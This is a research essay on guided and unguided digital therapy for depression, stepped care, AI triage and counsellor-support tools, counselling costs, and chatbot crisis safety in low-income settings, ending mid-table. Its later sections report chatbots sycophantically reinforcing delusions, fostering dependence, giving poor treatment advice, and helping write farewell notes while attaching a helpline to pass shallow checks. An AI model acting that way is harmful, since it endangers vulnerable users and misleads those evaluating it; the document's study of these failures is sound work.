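*Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression* (Karyotaki, Efthimiou and colleagues, 2021) compared guided with unguided programmes using the individual records of 8,107 people from 36 trials. The programmes typically had eight online sessions over about nine weeks, and the people guiding participants ranged from lay people to licensed psychologists. Few trials compared the two directly, so the researchers also used trials that compared either one with usual care or a waiting list.

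After treatment, people with a helper scored 0.8 points lower on the PHQ-9 than people without one, with a margin of error from 0.2 to 1.4. Compared with usual care, having a helper nearly doubled the benefit of treatment, from 0.9 points to 1.7. Compared with a waiting list, it increased the benefit by about a third, from 2.5 points to 3.3. With a helper, 48% of people at least halved their score, compared with 37% without, so about nine people need a helper for one more to improve that much.

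The five trials that directly compared guided and unguided programmes gave a slightly smaller difference of 0.6 points, which could be due to chance. Other trials also point to a small effect. In *Treatment expectations and depressive symptoms in an internet-based intervention for depression*, a trial for mild depression, the guided groups did better by 0.15 SD. In *Efficacy of a Web-Based Intervention for Depressive Disorders*, the difference was 0.24 SD and not statistically significant. However, the "unguided" group in that trial could also contact a therapist with questions unrelated to the programme's content.

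Some published averages show a larger gap between guided and unguided programmes, but most of it may have nothing to do with guidance, because the figures come from different sets of trials with different comparison groups. *Efficacy of computer- and/or internet-based cognitive-behavioral guided self-management for depression in adults* reports an effect of 0.65 SD for programmes with up to ten minutes of guidance a week. *Exploring the Role of Persuasive Design in Unguided Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* reports 0.31 SD for unguided programmes, or 0.23 SD after a correction for trials that were probably never published.

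The trials may also overstate the benefit of unguided programmes, because many participants had already spoken to someone. *The effectiveness of self-guided interventions in adults* found larger effects in trials where a person had screened the participants. Someone who has described her symptoms to an interviewer may feel that somebody expects her to finish the course. A woman who downloads a chatbot by herself has had no such conversation, so she may benefit less than the average for unguided programmes. Trials with screening may differ in other ways, though, and the review rated most of the trials as having a moderate to high risk of bias.

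### Does the helper improve the treatment or just keep people in it?

Helpers have a clearer effect on attendance than on symptoms. In the trials that reported attendance, people completed an average of 76% of sessions with a helper and 54% without. *Man vs. machine* (2022), a review of 31 trials with 6,215 people, compared human guidance with automated guidance. Human guidance increased adherence by 0.26 to 0.29 SD but improved symptoms by only 0.11 SD. Helpers with higher qualifications did not get better results, which is encouraging for places that can hire only lay people.

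Getting people to use a tool more does not always improve their health. *Self-directed Technology-Based Therapeutic Methods for Adult Patients Receiving Mental Health Services* describes an anxiety trial in which phone or email guidance raised completion rates without improving anxiety. In Mexico, longer access to Mindsurf led to more use but no further improvement.

The results over time suggest that a helper mainly speeds up recovery. The table shows how many PHQ-9 points better off people were than those with usual care, according to Karyotaki, Efthimiou and colleagues.

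| Time of measurement | With a helper | Without a helper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After treatment | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Six months after the start | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Twelve months after the start | 0.5 | 0.6 |

People without a helper kept their modest gain for at least six months, while the extra gain from having a helper disappeared. A weekly call may lift people's mood only while the calls continue, or it may get them through the exercises sooner. Only eight trials contributed to each of the later figures.

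We can learn little about safety from these averages. The helpers in Lebanon also looked for signs of suicide risk and abuse. If a helper finds three people in danger among several hundred, the average PHQ-9 score hardly changes, even though finding them may be her most valuable work that year.

### Would a generative chatbot still need a helper?

The programmes in these pooled trials mostly presented fixed lessons. A generative chatbot can reword an exercise, adapt it to a user's day, praise her for trying it and remind her to continue. Helpers in Jordan and Lebanon did much the same, so a chatbot might make helpers less necessary. Even with the older programmes, human guidance reduced symptoms by only 0.11 SD more than automated guidance, so a chatbot would not have to improve on them much to close the gap.

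A chatbot also offers more privacy than a weekly call, which is hard to hide in a crowded home. Dardas and colleagues note that many young Jordanians hide their distress. In interviews, they also found a tension between using lay helpers and the expectation that a qualified professional should provide care. Some people might prefer a chatbot with no calls.

But a program is easy to ignore. In Lebanon, participants made an "oral contract" with a person who would notice if they broke it, and a chatbot's reminder may not create the same obligation. Most of the Mexican women using Mindsurf stopped within weeks, even though it could converse. A helper can also find out why someone has stopped responding and catch bad advice, though scripted programs largely avoid giving it.

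Mindsurf reduced depression by about 0.3 SD, roughly the same as the average older unguided programme, so the results so far do not suggest that a chatbot's conversation makes a human helper unnecessary. The two figures come from different people and different control groups, and newer models may do better. For now, a reasonable guess is that a helper would add about as much to a generative chatbot as to an older programme.

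A trial could settle the matter by randomly assigning people in a low-income country to one of four groups:

- the chatbot with automatic reminders
- the same chatbot and reminders, plus a 15-minute call each week
- the same chatbot and reminders, plus a single call at the start
- enhanced usual care

All four groups would need the same emergency contact. People would have to sign up through the app, because a screening interview would give everyone the human contact the trial is meant to test. The researchers should include enough people with severe depression to analyse them separately, and follow everyone for a year, including those who stop using the chatbot.

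Such a trial would have to be much larger than the STARS trial, which had 344 people in total. The difference of 0.8 PHQ-9 points is about 0.15 SD, and by a standard calculation, reliably detecting an effect of that size takes about 700 people per group. If half of the participants stopped answering, as in Lebanon, each group would need about 1,400.

### What this implies for a severity limit

The average of 0.8 points hides a clear pattern. The more depressed people were at the start, the more a helper added. Karyotaki, Efthimiou and colleagues used their statistical model to predict results for four fictional patients, in PHQ-9 points:

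| Patient | PHQ-9 at the start | Benefit over usual care with a helper | Benefit over usual care without a helper | Extra benefit from the helper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single unemployed woman, 35 | 25 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Single employed woman, 41 | 14 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Employed man with a partner, 55 | 10 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Man with a partner, 65 | 8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | −0.2 |

The researchers found that the benefit of a helper depended more on severity than on patients' age, sex or work. Among people who scored 5 to 9, a helper made little or no difference, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a worthwhile benefit. With a helper, 55% of people who scored 15 to 19 at least halved their score, compared with 40% without one.

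Some programmes already ration human contact this way. In the German EVIDENT trial, people who scored 5 to 9 used an online programme alone, while those who scored 10 to 14 also got a weekly email from a trained supporter, according to *Maintaining Outcomes of Internet-Delivered Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for Depression*. Kaya Guides likewise reserves its calls for people with moderate or severe depression. The evidence supports this rule where there are helpers, but too few for everyone.

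It does not support turning severely depressed people away where there are no helpers. In the table, the unguided programme's benefit over usual care is about one point for all four patients, including the woman who scores 25, who loses the most by not having a helper. Our farmer, who scores 14, would lose about a point by not having one, if results from mostly Western trials apply to her. If the alternative is no treatment, a PHQ-9 limit of 15 would only deny people a small benefit.

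The stronger reason for a limit is safety. STARS and Step-by-Step both excluded people at imminent risk of suicide, so neither trial shows that a chatbot alone, or even a guided programme, is safe for them. A PHQ-9 total is a poor substitute for asking about that risk directly, since a person who scores 12 can be suicidal and one who scores 20 may not be. Scores also change, so a tool should keep measuring them. The STARS chatbot asked two questions about depression in every second session, and a programme could use such answers to decide whom a helper should call next.

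If there are too few helpers for weekly calls, one call at the start might be the best use of their time. With the same 20 hours a week, they could cover 3,600 people a year instead of 720. The evidence that a first conversation helps comes only from comparing different trials, so the next trial should test the single call in its own group.

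## Should AI direct people to scarce human care or take its place?

A weekly call lets each helper support more people, but where counselling is scarce, a programme still has to decide who gets a full course of it. A health ministry can use an AI tool to help make that choice, or it can use the tool instead of counsellors. It is probably best to start everyone on the tool and keep the counsellors for people who do not improve. Most users would still never see a counsellor, so the tool would be their only provider.

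### How stepped care works

In stepped care, people start with the least intensive suitable treatment and move to a more intensive one if it doesn't help enough. Roos, Witteveen and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a scalable, remotely delivered stepped-care intervention for psychological distress*, tested a typical version among 218 Polish migrant workers in the Netherlands. The table shows the five decisions they had to make.

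| Decision | What the Dutch trial did |
| --- | --- |
| First assessment | Ten questions about distress (the K10, scored from 10 to 50) and a short video interview to check for imminent suicide risk and severe illness |
| Starting step | Doing What Matters in Times of Stress, a WHO self-help course with five weekly online modules, an introductory call and optional weekly support from a trained volunteer |
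| Date of review | Six weeks after people got access to the course |
| Rule for moving up | A K10 score of 16 or more |
| Capacity of the next step | Ten volunteers, trained to give five hour-long video sessions of Problem Management Plus |

The rule for moving up excluded few people. Of the 95 who answered the questions at the review, 85 still scored 16 or more, which was also the cut-off for joining the trial. The average participant had joined with a score of 30, so people could improve a great deal and still qualify. That was manageable with ten volunteers for about a hundred people, but a ministry with fewer counsellors per person would need a stricter rule. The average PHQ-9 score after the self-help course was 9.7, so a cut-off of 10 would probably have moved up about half of the group.

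The timing of the review also involves a trade-off, because an early review sends some people to human care who would soon have recovered without it, while a late one leaves others in a treatment that isn't working. In the Netherlands, it took about ten weeks on average to get from the start of the trial to the first session of Problem Management Plus, which is a long wait for someone who was never going to benefit from self-help.

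Not every patient has to start with the least intensive care. *Stratified Stepped-Care for Reducing Suicide Attempts and Self-Harm in Youth* (2026) describes a programme that used structured risk assessments to match young people to treatments, including dialectical behavioural therapy, an intensive treatment for self-harm. The programme reduced self-harm and depression more than the comparison treatment did, but suicide attempts did not clearly differ.

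### What trials of stepped care found

MANAS, the older trial in Goa that had different results in public and private clinics, tested stepped care. According to the review *Educational and Training Interventions Aimed at Healthcare Workers*, it covered 2,796 adults at 24 clinics. A lay counsellor with two months' training managed each patient's care, offered non-drug treatment and referred patients who did not get better to the clinic's doctor. A visiting psychiatrist saw people at high risk and those whom nothing else had helped.

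In the public clinics, patients in the programme were 30% less likely than the comparison group to have a common mental disorder over the next year, and 36% less likely to plan or attempt suicide. *Lay counsellors may help tackle depression in resource-poor settings* (Medical Xpress, 2010) suggests that the private clinics showed little benefit because ordinary care there was already as good. Continuity of care might be one reason. Buttorff, in *Economic evaluation of a task-shifting intervention in India*, notes that private patients pay to see the same doctor each time, while public patients pay nothing but may see a different doctor at every visit. If so, a referral system helps most where nobody has been keeping track of the patient, which is also where an AI tool is most likely to be the only provider.

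More recent trials have paired the two WHO programmes used in the Netherlands. *Effectiveness of a stepped-care programme of WHO psychological interventions* (Purgato, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2025) tested the same sequence with 217 migrants in Italy. Both trials used a combined PHQ-9 and GAD-7 score, which ranges from 0 to 48. The table shows how many points better the stepped-care group scored than people receiving ordinary care.

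| Trial | After self-help | After Problem Management Plus | At about five months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Netherlands | 5.9 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| Italy | 3.7 | 6.4 | 3.5 |

In both countries, the benefit at five months was about the same as the benefit after self-help alone. The second step may still have helped, because the gap between the groups might have closed without it. In the Netherlands, 3% of each group had recovered fully after self-help, and at five months 13% of the stepped-care group had, compared with 3% of the others. To find out what the second step adds, researchers would have to randomly assign people who are still unwell after self-help to counselling or to no further treatment. Neither trial did this, and neither tested sending everyone straight to counselling.

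In a trial of stepped care in the Netherlands, 70 of the 85 people who qualified for Problem Management Plus started it, despite critics' worry that people will give up after a first treatment fails. But everyone in the trial had spoken to someone in a 15-minute support call before treatment. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of a Digital Stepped‐Care Program* tested the same two steps with long-term care workers, and a helper called every participant each week during the self-help course. These trials therefore support starting with software and a helper. They don't show that people who have used only a chatbot will turn up for counselling, and Roos and colleagues recommend testing the first step without guidance.

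### Software that finds people and refers them

A tool can also identify people who need care and leave the treatment to others. SMART Mental Health, a programme in rural India, gives village health workers and doctors a shared list of people at high risk of depression, anxiety or self-harm. *Barriers and Facilitators in the Implementation of the Systematic Medical Appraisal, Referral, and Treatment (SMART) Mental Health Digital Intervention* describes a traffic-light display that shows the health worker which people have not yet seen the doctor, and automated prompts that remind her to follow up. The doctor has a tablet with advice adapted from a WHO treatment guide. The software appears to follow fixed rules, so it is similar to AI triage but not an example of it.

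*The pieces are already built*, an article that calls for India to expand such programmes, cites a trial with 9,928 participants. After a year, 74.7% of high-risk adults in the SMART areas were in remission, compared with 50.6% elsewhere. The programme also included a campaign against stigma, so the difference can't be attributed to the software alone.

The ARTEMIS trial adapted the same platform for adolescents aged 10 to 19 in 60 slum communities in Delhi and Vijayawada. It enrolled 3,739 adolescents, 47.1% of whom were at high risk of depression or self-harm, though the rate in the slums as a whole may be different. The South First's *Women, apps, and door-to-door care* (2026) describes how local women with secondary schooling visited teenagers at home and entered their answers in an app, which ranked the teenagers by severity so that the worst affected would see a doctor first.

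The women got about 86% of the high-risk adolescents in the programme to see a doctor at least once during the year. The effect on depression was much smaller. After a year, the average PHQ-9 score was 4.05 in the programme and 4.92 in the comparison group, a difference about half as large as the one Mindsurf made in Mexico. Remission rates were 68.2% and 59.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. The George Institute, which ran the trial, describes this in *The George Institute led landmark study improves adolescent mental health* as "maintaining steady recovery rates". The trial was designed to detect a difference of 15 percentage points, so it was too small to confirm a more modest one. Depressed teenagers also often recover without treatment, which leaves less room for any programme to raise the recovery rate.

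In Vijayawada, the researchers could not recruit a government psychiatrist, and only 10.1% of the 109 adolescents referred to a psychiatrist saw one. In Delhi, one government psychiatrist agreed to visit the slums, and 75% of those referred made contact. Both cities used the same app. An AI tool that sorts people perfectly would have done no better in Vijayawada, because almost no psychiatric care was available to the people referred.

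### AI that helps the counsellor

Other projects use software to make counsellors better at their work or to reduce the time their supervisors need.

| Project | What the software does | Tested with | Results for patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SMART Mental Health, rural India | Lists high-risk people and prompts health workers and doctors | 9,928 adults in a randomised trial | Higher remission than in the comparison group |
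| ARTEMIS, Delhi and Vijayawada | Ranks adolescents by severity and links volunteers with doctors | 3,739 adolescents in a trial with a comparison group | Slightly lower depression scores, no clear difference in remission |
| PracticePal, rural India | Reminds patients of their homework and reports to the counsellor | 30 patients | Large improvement, but no comparison group |
| shamiriAI, Kenya | Rates recorded sessions for the supervisor | 52 sessions | Not measured |
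| CATSCoach, Zimbabwe | Role-plays clients and gives the counsellor feedback | More than 40 counsellors | Not measured |
| Assistant for para-counsellors, Bangladesh | Helps the counsellor prepare for sessions and review them | No results yet | No results yet |

PracticePal is a scripted Hindi chatbot that accompanies the Healthy Activity Programme. Village health workers gave 30 patients six sessions of counselling at home. Between sessions, patients used the chatbot to schedule activities, rate their mood and watch short videos, and the health worker got a weekly summary of what they had done. Agrawal (2025), in *A Conversational Agent (PracticePal) to Support the Delivery of a Brief Behavioral Activation Treatment*, reports that the average PHQ-9 score fell from 13.2 to 3.8. All 30 patients were also having counselling that works well without a chatbot, so the drop is almost no evidence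 of PracticePal's own effect.

After the fifth session, 28 of the study's 30 patients were still using the chatbot, whereas 10% of the Mexican women opened Mindsurf in the last week. The chatbot patients had borrowed phones for the study, and someone they knew would ask about their homework. Health workers also said that some families objected to counselling visits but did not mind a female relative looking at her phone.

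In Kenya, young adults without professional qualifications lead group sessions for secondary school students, but supervisors can listen to only a fraction of them. To address this, shamiriAI transcribes the recordings, removes personal details and scores each session from 1 to 7 on six qualities, such as clarity and skill. Lilan, Mochama and colleagues, in *Automated Fidelity Monitoring of Lay-Delivered Mental Health Interventions Using Large Language Models*, compared its scores with those of human supervisors for sessions led by 47 of these counsellors.

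The software got roughly a third of the words wrong, which is understandable when speakers switch between English, Kiswahili and Sheng, a local slang. Its scores averaged 5.1, against 5.9 for the supervisors. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 means none, results for the six qualities ranged from −0.06 to 0.20. On a second measure, agreement was much higher for three of the qualities, and even higher than between human raters. This is probably because most sessions got similar scores, so the software could come close to the right number without telling good sessions from bad ones. A supervisor choosing which session to listen to needs software that can tell them apart. Lilan and colleagues plan a trial to find out whether supervision with the tool improves counsellors' skills or students' mental health.

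CATSCoach, a WhatsApp chatbot, has a similar weakness. It lets young people who counsel children and adolescents living with HIV rehearse difficult conversations. Dimagi, which develops it with the Zimbabwean organisation Zvandiri, reports that users liked it but that it rated them all at level 3 (competent) on the EQUIP scale, however they answered. These ratings could give counsellors false confidence. The tool may still be good for practice, but a programme shouldn't use it to decide who may see clients.

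In Bangladesh, researchers from the University of Toronto and two local organisations have $1.8 million to build an assistant for para-counsellors, who are often the only source of support in their area. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Syed Ishtiaque Ahmed leads project pioneering culturally grounded AI*, the assistant will never speak to patients, and counsellors can edit or discard all its suggestions. It is also meant to handle expressions such as *manoshik chap*, which can refer to economic, social or spiritual troubles but which a model might reduce to "anxiety".

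Keeping a counsellor between the AI and the patient is probably safer. But none of the projects that use generative AI this way has shown a benefit for patients, while the Mindsurf chatbot in Mexico is supported by a large randomised trial. A ministry that buys an AI assistant for its counsellors is therefore taking a bigger risk that the tool won't help patients than it may realise.

### A hypothetical district with 200 courses of counselling

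Suppose that 1,000 people in a district have at least moderate depression and that its lay counsellors can give 200 courses of treatment a year. The district could offer counselling by order of arrival, give everyone an AI tool and no counselling, or start everyone on the tool and offer counselling to those who do not improve. To compare these, we need some assumptions:

- All 1,000 people can and do use the tool if someone offers it.
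- For every 100 people who use the tool, 10 recover who would otherwise have stayed depressed.
- For every 100 people who get counselling, 15 recover who would otherwise have stayed depressed, even if the tool has already failed them.
- After eight weeks with the tool, 60% of users are still depressed.
- Offering the tool does not change the number of counselling courses.

The recovery figures are rough guesses based on trials. In Mexico, access to the app reduced the share of women with at least moderate depression by 12 percentage points, but the comparison with a waiting list probably overstates the benefit. Karyotaki and colleagues found that about one in seven people had a clear extra improvement with a lay counsellor. The table gives the number of extra recoveries in a year, first under these assumptions and then with one of them changed.

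| | Main assumptions | Only 27% can use the tool | Tool helps 2 in 100 | Counselling does not help people the tool has failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counselling by order of arrival | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| AI for everyone, no counselling | 100 | 27 | 20 | 100 |
| AI first, then counselling | 130 | 51 | 50 | 100 |

AI for everyone beats counselling by order of arrival because it reaches five times as many people, although it does less for each of them. But counselling by order of arrival is better if fewer than 3 in every 100 people in need recover because of the tool. That could happen because the tool is weak or because few people can use it. The 27% in the table is the share of people in low-income countries who are online.

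AI first has the best result, or ties for it, in every column. It would do worse than counselling by order of arrival only if the tool did little good and also kept people away from counsellors. For example, if the tool helped 2 in 100 people, AI first would do worse only if people took up fewer than 67 of the 200 counselling courses. The evidence on whether AI tools keep people away from counsellors is mixed. Mindsurf users in Mexico became more likely to see a therapist, while Kai users in Israel became less likely to say they would.

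The column for limited access also shows the danger of making an app the only route to counselling. Of 270 users, 162 would still be depressed after eight weeks and would all get counselling, but 38 of the 200 available courses would go unused while the 730 people without access to the tool got nothing. If those 730 people could go straight to a counsellor, all 200 courses would be used and there would be 57 extra recoveries instead of 51.

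Counting recoveries gives every illness equal weight, however serious it is. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 people also have psychosis or another severe illness that no chatbot has been shown to treat. If people were seen in order of arrival, about 10 of the 50 would reach a counsellor, who could refer them to a hospital. With AI for everyone, none would. With AI first, all 50 could go directly to a counsellor if the first assessment identified them, but software may fail to do so. AI for everyone is therefore the worst of the three options for these people, even if it helps many others.

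Offering AI first does not end the shortage either. Under the main assumptions, 600 people are still depressed at the review and 200 of them get counselling. The other 400 have only a tool that has not helped them enough. Under the Dutch rule for moving people up to counselling, almost 900 might qualify for the 200 courses. The district would have to rank them, and current symptoms are a better basis than sign-up date. In the Dutch trial, the effect at five months was 0.77 SD for people who started with severe distress and 0.43 SD for the others, though Roos and colleagues caution that the trial was too small to confirm this difference.

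### What lay counselling costs

Lay counselling is cheaper than comparisons between AI and professional therapy suggest. In *The wellbeing cost-effectiveness of StrongMinds and Friendship Bench*, McGuire, Dupret and colleagues (2024) evaluated two charities that provide it for the Happier Lives Institute. The Friendship Bench spends $16.50 per client, and StrongMinds, which runs six weekly group sessions mainly in Uganda and Zambia, spends $44.56. Mindsurf costs about $6 for six months, a little over a third as much as the Friendship Bench and about a seventh as much as StrongMinds.

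The Friendship Bench offers up to six sessions, but clients attend 1.12 on average, so $16.50 pays for little more than one session. The trial in Harare tested a much fuller programme, and its results may not apply to a single session. McGuire and colleagues call this their biggest uncertainty, though they point out that the first session takes clients through a full problem-solving cycle. Mindsurf's price excludes phones and data, and weekly calls would add far more. Even the $31 per participant that Kaya Guides hoped to reach is nearly twice what the Friendship Bench spends.

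The institute estimates that a benefit equal to one extra point on a 0 to 10 wellbeing scale for one person for a year costs $21 through the Friendship Bench, $25 through StrongMinds and $132 through cash transfers. These estimates include benefits to other household members, and the institute rates the evidence for both charities as low to moderate. The only randomised trial of a StrongMinds programme found very small effects. McGuire and colleagues give it limited weight because it was a pilot with inexperienced, poorly supervised facilitators and 44% of participants attended no sessions. Based on that trial alone, StrongMinds would be slightly less cost-effective than cash transfers. The institute has not published a comparable figure for an AI tool here, so such a tool can be compared with these programmes only on cost per person or with assumptions like those for the hypothetical district.

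Under those assumptions, an extra recovery costs $60 with the AI tool, $110 with counselling at the Friendship Bench's price and about $300 at StrongMinds' price. But if the tool helped 5 people in 100 instead of 10, an extra recovery with it would cost $120, and the Friendship Bench would be cheaper.

### When savings reach more people

The benefit of switching to a cheaper treatment depends on how the savings are spent. At the Friendship Bench's price, the district's 200 courses cost $3,300 a year. Suppose the ministry ends the counselling and gives those 200 people the AI tool instead, for $1,200. If it spends the remaining $2,100 on access for another 350 people, extra recoveries rise from 30 to 55. If the money goes back to the finance ministry, they fall to 20, because the tool is less effective than the counselling it replaced. The price per person is the same in both cases.

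Keeping the counsellors and adding the tool for all 1,000 people would cost $9,300 and produce 130 extra recoveries. This is the most expensive option, and some ministries could not afford it. But of the $6,000 spent on the tool, $4,800 would go to the 800 people who now get nothing. The case for AI is strongest for them, because it does not depend on the tool being as good as a counsellor.

Counsellors also do work that recovery counts don't measure. They can see people without phones, take over when the tool fails and notice when a client needs hospital care. Some of them go on to supervise the next group, as a volunteer counsellor did in Harare. Once a ministry closes their posts, everyone in an "AI first" system has to rely on the AI, and reopening the posts means finding and training people again.

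Cuts to human counselling can be gradual and hard to spot. A ministry might freeze recruitment while app use grows, then report that more people than ever are receiving care. To prevent such cuts, a funder could make its support for the tool conditional on a minimum number of counselling courses and require the ministry to publish the numbers of courses and app users each year. If courses fall as app use rises, the tool is replacing counsellors, even if its developers did not intend it to.

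## What should happen when a user is in danger?

When an AI tool is the only provider, its operator has to arrange in advance for a person to take over if a user is in danger. A lay counsellor who learns that a client plans to kill herself can stay with her, phone a supervisor and go with her to a clinic, but an AI tool can do none of this. Whether the handover works depends on which dangers the tool detects, how often it raises a false alarm, and who responds to its alerts.

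### What the tool has to recognise

People do not choose apps by diagnosis, so a chatbot for low mood will also have users with more dangerous problems.

| Danger | How it might appear in a chat | What the user may need from a person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suicide risk | Hopelessness, goodbyes, talk of a plan | Company, a safer home, follow-up |
| Psychosis | A fixed belief that neighbours are spying, or that the chatbot sends secret messages | An examination, usually medication |
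| Mania | Hardly any sleep, grand plans, reckless spending | Medication, and relatives who can slow things down |
| Violence at home | Fear of a partner, injuries with odd explanations | A safe place and a safe way to get there |
| Abuse of a child | A child's own account, or an adult's hint | An adult with the power to protect the child |
| Physical illness that looks like distress | Exhaustion from anaemia, a racing heart from thyroid disease, sudden confusion from an infection | A physical examination and tests |

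Mania is easy to mistake for recovery. Someone who swings from depression into mania may score lower on the PHQ-9, and a tool that tracks only this score would record an improvement. A chatbot can also treat physical illness as anxiety. If it teaches slow breathing to a man with chest pain, it may delay treatment for a heart attack. When a user faces violence at home, even a correct response can be dangerous, because the abuser may read the messages or answer the phone.

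### Harms from the tool itself

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) covers 119 articles on how chatbots built on large language models might damage mental health. The 32 theoretical articles alone described 22 kinds of risk and harm. Reinforced delusions, dependence and bad advice matter most for a tool that works alone, because no clinician is there to notice them.

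A chatbot can strengthen a delusion just by being agreeable. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, give the example of a user who thinks his neighbours are watching him. The chatbot treats the belief as reasonable, so he feels understood and shares more elaborate suspicions, and he becomes more certain with each round. The same warmth might help a lonely user, so this is hard to fix with a general rule about tone. But the research on psychosis is limited. Diel and colleagues found only seven articles on it, six of them theoretical.

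More research exists on dependence, but most of it can't separate cause from effect. In one survey that Diel and colleagues cite, 76% of 1,000 chatbot users showed mild to moderate dependence on a questionnaire that nobody has checked against clinical diagnoses. A study that followed 3,843 adolescents found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but not the reverse. In an experiment with 981 people, the kind of chatbot use the researchers assigned made no significant difference, though people who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse. Unhappy people may turn to chatbots more. Even so, someone with no other support has more to lose if the service closes. When the companion chatbot Soulmate shut down, users compared the loss to a death.

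Bad advice is harder to spot than an openly dangerous reply. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) asked 41 models what they would recommend in 19 cases, and had 29 of them rate long lists of treatments for the same cases. The models mostly recommended treatments they rated well. But when asked about one type of treatment, such as medication, they more often recommended as a first choice something they had rated below zero, though they usually attached conditions. Our farmer has no doctor to ask about such a suggestion, so she would have to judge it herself.

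### Documented cases and measured rates

The best-known cases of harm come from news reports and lawsuits. ICT&health's *Generative AI and mental health* (2026) describes an analysis of 71 news articles covering 36 cases, some of them suicides. Such cases justify looking for a problem, but they can't show how common it is, because nobody knows how many similar users came to no harm or how many cases went unreported. The reports also rarely establish that the chatbot caused the harm.

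OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users, or more than a million people, show signs of severe distress, such as suicidal thoughts or delusions. The estimate doesn't measure how many of them ChatGPT made worse.

Diel and colleagues found no study that measured how often a chatbot's bad replies damage users' health. Most of the research on mental health support tested replies to invented patients, and real users might ignore a bad reply. The one survey in this group suggested that harm from such replies is uncommon among regular users. The review deliberately excluded articles about benefits, so it can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good. Experts on a panel reported in the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* thought chatbots are probably harming people but that nobody can measure how much.

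### How current models do on crisis tests

The broadest recent test is *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, September 2026), which put 33 models through 200 simulated conversations of up to 20 turns. Most of the conversations involved suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or drug and alcohol misuse. The researchers varied the instructions and settings to get 125 versions in all. Another model graded the conversations and matched the consensus of human clinicians on 94% of the items compared.

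GPT-5.5 had the best overall score, 99 out of 100. On the part of the test that deals with danger, scores ranged from 52 to 96, and Claude Fable 5 scored highest. Nearly all the versions showed good clinical judgement, averaging 99.8. They were much worse at exploring the risk, which means asking whether the person has a plan, how soon they might act and what is holding them back. The average for this was 79.9 and the lowest score was 22.1, so a weak model can sound kind and sensible without finding out how much danger the user is in.

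Claude Fable 5's score of 96 on K-Bench measures how well it followed a clinical checklist, not the percentage of suicidal users it catches. K-Bench did not measure whether anyone got help, and it leaves out psychosis, mania, child abuse and physical illness. Even when two clinicians rated the severity of the same suicide risk, they agreed only 66% of the time.

Other tests also find that newer models are safer but still make mistakes. Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026) reports that the nonprofit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with dozens of models. The latest models were far less likely than their predecessors to encourage suicide or reinforce delusions. But most were still too willing to help with tasks such as writing a farewell note, even when the user's distress should have been obvious. Some gave a helpline number and the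 note in the same reply, which would pass a check that only looks for a helpline number.

These results apply to the specific model and instructions tested. In K-Bench, telling IBM's Granite 4.0 H Micro to act as a therapist raised its danger score by 18 points, but such instructions lowered the score in 37 of 61 comparisons. Anthropic reported that its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had got worse in some ways at responding to talk of suicide and self-harm, and that new instructions in its Claude app largely fixed this. A company that builds a therapy tool on either model writes its own instructions, so it can't count on that fix. A ministry should ask for test results from the exact version its citizens will use, and for new results whenever that version changes.

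### Long conversations

Weilnhammer and colleagues simulated 810 conversations between nine chatbots and users with different vulnerabilities. Concerning replies became more common as conversations went on, and the increase was steepest with users who showed signs of mania or psychosis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest overall risk and Grok 4 the highest. Newer models were generally safer, except for the Grok models.

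None of these conversations lasted more than ten turns. K-Bench allowed twenty, and some conversations still ended before the model reached safety planning. Women in the Mexican trial used Mindsurf for four hours on average, which probably means hundreds of messages. A test of a tool meant to be the only provider would have to run conversations with the same simulated user over weeks and check whether the tool remembers that she mentioned pills on the first day.

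Evidence from real conversations is more encouraging, at least for one tool, Ash. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,000 conversations with Ash from late 2025. Ash has a separate alarm that scans messages for suicide and self-harm and displays crisis contacts. The researchers used another program to check every conversation for danger, and psychologists then read those that it flagged and the alarm did not. They found no suicidal user who had not been shown crisis contacts, but they did find three mentions of self-harm after which no contacts were displayed.

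That is a much lower failure rate than Ash had in simulated tests, but it could be an underestimate, because nobody read the conversations in which neither program detected anything. Most of the researchers also work for Ash's maker. More importantly, the study counted a reply as a success if it showed the user crisis contacts. For an American, those contacts usually include a helpline that someone answers, but in a country without one, the same reply could count as a success without connecting the user to anyone.

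### Dangers other than suicide

A tool's results on tests of suicide risk are a poor guide to how it handles the other dangers. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in LLMs for Mental Health*, Gupta, Surolia and colleagues (2026) measured how well six models classified messages to Wysa, a mental health chatbot whose maker employs the researchers. GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, recognised 2.7% of messages about child abuse on its own and 50% when it could look up similar messages that clinicians had labelled. With the same lookup, its detection of panic attacks rose from 16% to 74%.

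Wysa has other safeguards that the study didn't test, so the complete system probably misses fewer cases. But a tool that costs a dollar a month is likely to use small, cheap models for some of its work. If an operator reports a single detection rate for "crises", the rate for abused children could still be very low.

### Other languages and wrong phone numbers

K-Bench was entirely in English. Vota (2026), in *$5 Million to Test If AI Chatbots Fail Users in Crisis*, points out that the tests used to judge model safety mostly assume English and the clinical practice of North America and Europe. *Large Language Models for Mental Health* (2026) cites earlier findings that models do worse in languages other than English.

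*Guiding Language Models to Be More Empathetic* (Faria, Moin and colleagues, 2026), a study in Bangladesh, suggests that the gap is widest where it matters most. The researchers collected real requests for help in Bangla and compared advice from three models with that of licensed psychologists. The table shows average scores for sensitivity, cultural fit, clarity and ethics on a scale of 1 to 5.

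| Source of advice | Depression | Sexual abuse | Self-destructive thoughts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychologists | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
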